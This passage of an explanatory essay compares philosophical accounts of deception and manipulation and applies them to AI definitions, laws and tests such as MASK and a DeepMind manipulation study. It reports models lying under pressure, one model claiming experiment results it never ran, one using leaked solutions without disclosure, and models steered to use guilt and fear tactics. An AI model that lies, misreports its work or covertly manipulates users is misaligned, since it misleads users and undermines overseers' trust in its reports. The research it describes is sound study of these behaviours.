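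Cohen thinks a simple lie can be manipulative, as when the swindler who poses as a police officer also gives his victim a role in his scheme. More broadly, he argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat lying as a model of manipulation. He thinks false implicature is a better model, because the speaker has to work out how the hearer will interpret a remark. When John asked about Valentino, for instance, Mary had to anticipate what he would infer from the news about mononucleosis.

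Cohen's view, if correct, affects the debate about whether lying is worse than misleading people by implicature. Most philosophers think it is, but Clea Rees has argued that misleading is worse, because it betrays people's trust in what speakers imply as well as in what they assert. Cohen suggests that misleading might sometimes be worse for a different reason, because it adds the wrong of manipulation to that of deception. On the subset view this explanation fails, because liars are manipulators too. Even on Cohen's view, it applies only when the manipulation is wrong.

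### How Cohen changed his position

In a footnote to his 2018 paper, Cohen wrote that one could see deceptions as a distinct subset of manipulations or see the two as separate, and that he preferred the subset view. He did not argue for it, because none of his main claims depended on it. Krstić and Saville developed the suggestion a year later, though they rejected his accounts of both deception and manipulation. By 2023, Cohen was arguing against the subset view.

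The change depends on an ambiguity in the 2018 paper, which suggests defining manipulation as intentional influence "by means that compromise good judgment". Giving false information to someone who reasons well might count as compromising their judgment, because it leads them to the wrong conclusion. In that case, all deception is manipulation. But one could also say that their judgment is working perfectly with bad information, in which case a simple lie like Smith's is not manipulation. Cohen's argument about Grumpy works only on the second reading.

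### Where Noggle and Cohen stand now

Cohen argues in his 2025 book on manipulation that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples, with no sharp boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence. He thinks the concept depends on the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism, which he calls "mechanification". An influence fits this metaphor better the more it involves getting into someone's head, exploiting their vulnerabilities, hiding what one is doing, affecting them in ways they don't want, or departing from what people would expect in the situation.

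If this is right, the question of whether every deception is a manipulation may have no simple answer. Intentional deceivers always hide something, so every intentional deception has at least one of the features on Cohen's list. Iago's treatment of Othello has nearly all of them. Smith hides that he knows the way, and the passerby presumably wanted directions, but Smith exploits no particular vulnerability and hardly gets into the passerby's head. His lie is at most a very weak example of manipulation. This explains why people might hesitate over the case, but makes the partial-overlap view less precise, because there is no exact point at which a deception stops being manipulative.

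The *Journal of Practical Ethics* has organised a debate between Noggle and Cohen. In *Manipulation: A Debate*, the special issue's editors, De Marco and Davies, announced four articles for September 2026, in which each philosopher introduces his view and responds to the other's. Four other authors are due to comment in March 2027. The announced topics are what manipulation is and whether it is wrong, not deception as such. According to the journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026), Noggle's main article discusses the four main elements of the Mistake Account, while Cohen's examines the "basic moral status" of manipulation. In late July 2026, the journal still listed Cohen's main article as accepted but not yet published.

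Noggle and Cohen disagree sharply about whether manipulation is immoral. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that it is presumptively immoral because it gets people to make mistakes, and mistakes are bad. Cohen thinks manipulation seems bad only because people focus on extreme examples. In his article for the debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that manipulation is too important to human relations and cooperation to be "bad at its core".

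Part of this disagreement is about which acts to call manipulation. Cohen counts it as manipulation to use non-rational influences to calm someone's insecurities so that a social interaction goes more smoothly. By Noggle's 1996 standard, this is not manipulation if the influencer sincerely thinks the insecurities are unwarranted, because it moves the person's emotions closer to the ideal. If the influencer uses an insincere compliment, however, Noggle can object that it induces a mistaken belief, and Cohen can object that it is a deception. Cohen regards deception as pro tanto wrong, though he denies that manipulation is.

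## How do AI definitions, rules and tests separate deception from manipulation?

AI researchers take many of their ideas about manipulation from philosophers, and often adopt the subset view too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites Noggle and follows Susser and colleagues in treating deception as a special case of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also treats deception as a kind of manipulation and takes the phrase "faulty mental state" from Noggle.

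Carroll and colleagues' reason is that manipulation doesn't have to involve false beliefs. This shows that some manipulations are not deceptions, but not that every deception is a manipulation, which is the claim Cohen disputes.

Other writers on AI treat manipulation as a kind of deception. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect, while manipulation avoids doing so "by deceiving people". Taken literally, this is Goodin's view that all manipulation is deception.

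### What counts as deception or manipulation by an AI system

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Unlike the traditional definition, this one doesn't mention the deceiver's intentions or beliefs, but the word "systematic" still excludes one-off errors.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* defines AI deception as inducing false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes", and bases its formal definition on theories of animal signalling. For example, a harmless hoverfly's wasp-like stripes keep birds away, and biologists can call this deception without supposing that the fly intends anything. But requiring a benefit makes some ordinary deceptions hard to classify, such as a lie told purely to comfort someone. The traditional definition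 counts that lie as deception even if the liar gains nothing.

For manipulation, Carroll and colleagues propose four criteria instead of a definition:

- **Incentive:** training rewards the system for changing people's behaviour or mental states.
- **Intent:** the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
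- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Bělohrad similarly reclassified open manipulation as coercion. The camping trip is a counterexample to both claims.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes a tool for exposing manipulative tactics, defines manipulation more permissively, as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. It describes manipulation as "often" covert, so open guilt trips can count. The definition resembles Cohen's idea that manipulators interfere with how people reason. Read literally, it also implies that deception and manipulation only partly overlap, since Smith's "No clue!" exploits no weakness in the passerby's judgment.

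### Can a machine intend to deceive?

The traditional definition of deception requires intention, and so do most accounts of manipulation. If chatbots have no intentions, then by these definitions they neither deceive nor manipulate anyone, whatever their users end up believing. Noggle's 1996 account is also hard to apply to machines because whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standards for belief and emotion. A chatbot without such standards could not try to make someone fall short of them.

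One response is to use a less demanding definition of intention. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that effect serves an objective. They add that this doesn't imply that the system has, or lacks, a mind. They also describe a stricter test by Henry Ashton, modelled on criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen it, and benefited from it. This test is difficult to apply to a language model because nobody can directly observe what the model foresees. Leaving intention out, however, can make a definition too broad. A recommender system trying options at random might hit on a covert and harmful one, which seems more like an accident than manipulation.

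Researchers have since gained some access to what models represent internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The tool's explanations at that point described the model as inventing the experiment.

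This is some evidence that the model represented its own statement as false, and so was not making an honest mistake. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive. Larry, the storyteller in Cohen's example, also knows that his stories are false, and whether he deceives anyone depends on whether deception requires more than that knowledge.

Vladimir Krstić replies that deception needs only a misleading *function*. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people may rate a confident answer highly even when it is wrong. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why language models often sound authoritative when they are mistaken. If they are right, the models have that tone partly because it misled the raters. The tone would then have a misleading function, although neither the company nor the model intended to mislead. If a model gives a wrong date because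 of a gap in its knowledge, that would not be deception unless training had favoured such errors because they misled people.

Michael Klenk similarly argues that manipulators need not intend to bypass or corrupt anyone's reasoning. They need only be indifferent to whether their influence gives people reasons. For example, a recommender system might keep someone watching a long series because people dislike abandoning what they have already put time into. If the system selects videos only for how long people watch, whether anyone has a good reason to continue doesn't affect the selection.

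Klenk's condition may be too easy to meet. A system with no attitudes is indifferent to everything, including whether it gives reasons, so the condition has to apply to how people or training selected the method of influence. Even then, cheerful background music and much harmless advertising could meet it.

These replies also affect whether deception is a kind of manipulation. If training favoured a behaviour because it misleads people, it didn't favour that behaviour for giving them good reasons. Combining Krstić's condition with Klenk's therefore gives something like the subset view. But if we combine Park's definition of deception, which doesn't require intention, with Susser's definition of manipulation, which does, then a machine without intentions can deceive people but not manipulate them.

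### Rules that avoid the question

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so a regulator who finds a deceptive technique need not decide whether it is also manipulative, or vice versa. The harm requirement does more to limit the ban. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, Article 5 applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, *significant* harm. The shopkeeper with the cash discount would presumably fall outside the ban whether he had deceived his customers or manipulated them.

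Laws also differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that financial market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading does not require intent either, though courts still treat proof of intent as important evidence.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its models to have. It lists being non-deceptive and being non-manipulative separately. It treats misleading framing and selective emphasis as ways of deceiving, even when every statement is true. Cohen's narrower definition would count many such cases as manipulation but not deception. The separate entries don't commit Anthropic to the partial-overlap view, because a list can include both a category and one of its kinds, as in "no dogs, no pets".

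### One hundred bad replies

Definitions matter more when people count cases of deception and manipulation. Suppose a company reviews 100 bad replies from its chatbot. Twenty are lies told just to end a topic, like Smith's lie. Thirty are lies that play on the user's psychology. Another 25 are true statements framed so that users misread them, like the cash discount, but with no false implicature. The last 25 are open guilt trips that make users feel guiltier than they should. Assume that users believe all the lies and misread all the framed truths, and that the chatbot has whatever intentions the definitions require.

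| Replies | Number | Noggle's account with the traditional definition of deception | Cohen's account | Test for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to end a topic | 20 | Both | Deception only | Found |
| Lies that play on psychology | 30 | Both | Both | Found |
| Truths framed to mislead | 25 | Both | Manipulation only | Missed |
| Open guilt trips | 25 | Manipulation only | Manipulation only | Missed |
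| **Total** | **100** | **75 deceptions, 100 manipulations, 75 both** | **50 deceptions, 80 manipulations, 30 both** | **50 found** |

If manipulation has to be covert, as Carroll and colleagues suspect, the guilt trips don't count as manipulation. That leaves 75 manipulative replies, the same 75 that are deceptive under the traditional definition.

Now suppose the company trains the chatbot to stop telling the 30 psychological lies, and the chatbot misleads users with carefully framed truths instead. On Cohen's account, deceptions fall from 50 to 20 while manipulations stay at 80. The number of false statements counted by the test falls by the same amount, so the company can report a 60% improvement, even though nothing has improved on Noggle's account.

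This would matter less if it were much harder to mislead people with the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories with language models. Models that were free to lie could substantially increase belief in a conspiracy. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective. Fallis's point that accurate wording can mislead just as well therefore seems to hold better for prices than for conspiracy theories. A chatbot can mislead people about a discount without inventing anything, but it is hard to make a good case for a faked moon landing using only accurate information.

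### Testing for lies

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests for false statements of roughly the kind in the table. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes the traditional definition of lying from Mahon's encyclopedia entry.

In this test, a model gets a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request for a press statement from a company with something to hide. Separately, it answers neutral questions meant to find out what it believes, and its answers are checked for consistency. Another language model then identifies the position each answer takes. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. A model that repeats its own honest mistake is inaccurate but not lying.

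The benchmark has 1,500 examples, and Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, though not steadily. In late October 2026, the top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard was 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.33%. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it to. Its reasoning described these claims as false but "low-harm".

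The honesty score is the proportion of cases in which a model does not lie, so evasive answers raise it. Scale Labs reports that models evade the question or show no clear belief in roughly 25–35% of cases. MASK would probably record lies like Smith's as evasive. A chatbot that knows the way to the market and says "No clue!" has lied about what it knows, but it has made no claim about where the street leads. If all 20 of the lies to end a topic took this form, MASK would detect only 30 of the 100 bad replies.

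MASK also measures something narrower than deception. It doesn't require anyone to believe the model's statement, and Ren and colleagues wrote an intent to mislead into the scenarios without checking whether the model had it. In some prompts, the user directly asks for the falsehood, so receiving it doesn't deceive them, although it might deceive other people if the user publishes it.

MASK also does not cover misleading by omission. Anthropic tests one kind separately, by giving models programming tasks whose files accidentally include the solution. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. As with Carson's tax adviser, this is deception on the traditional definition only if the model intended users to believe something false, here that it had worked out the answer itself. The test does not establish that the model had this intention.

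### Testing for manipulation

Manipulation is harder than deception to score from a transcript, so researchers often measure whether people change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

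The covert chatbot comes much closer to manipulation. It hid its purpose and argued against whatever the person already thought, which suggests indifference to which view had the best reasons behind it. Yet it shifted opinions only about a tenth as much as the open conversation did, so the size of an opinion shift is a poor measure of manipulation. The result doesn't show that covert influence is weak in general, because the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert arguments had to wait for the subject to come up.

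People also change their minds because they have learned something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, largely because they could produce more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the information was accurate and relevant, the people it persuaded were not manipulated on any of the main philosophical accounts.

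Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by measuring manipulative behaviour and its results separately. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave an initial opinion, then either talked to the model or read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave another version a hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

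A language model measured manipulative behaviour by searching the public policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions.

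Both versions of the model changed opinions on public policy more than the cards did. The version instructed to manipulate gave manipulative replies more than three times as often as the other, but there was no significant difference in how many people changed their minds. The tactics may have mattered more on health, where that version was better at getting people to switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion.

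Akbulut and colleagues' list of tactics also doesn't quite match their definition. They define deception as a kind of manipulation, but a plain lie is not on the list unless it is also something like a false promise or a false deadline. Of the 100 bad replies, the list would cover the 25 guilt trips and any of the 30 psychological lies that used one of the eight tactics, so between 25 and 55 in total. It would probably leave out the lies told to end a topic and the truths framed to mislead. So although their definition adopts the subset view, what they count is closer to manipulation as Cohen understands it.
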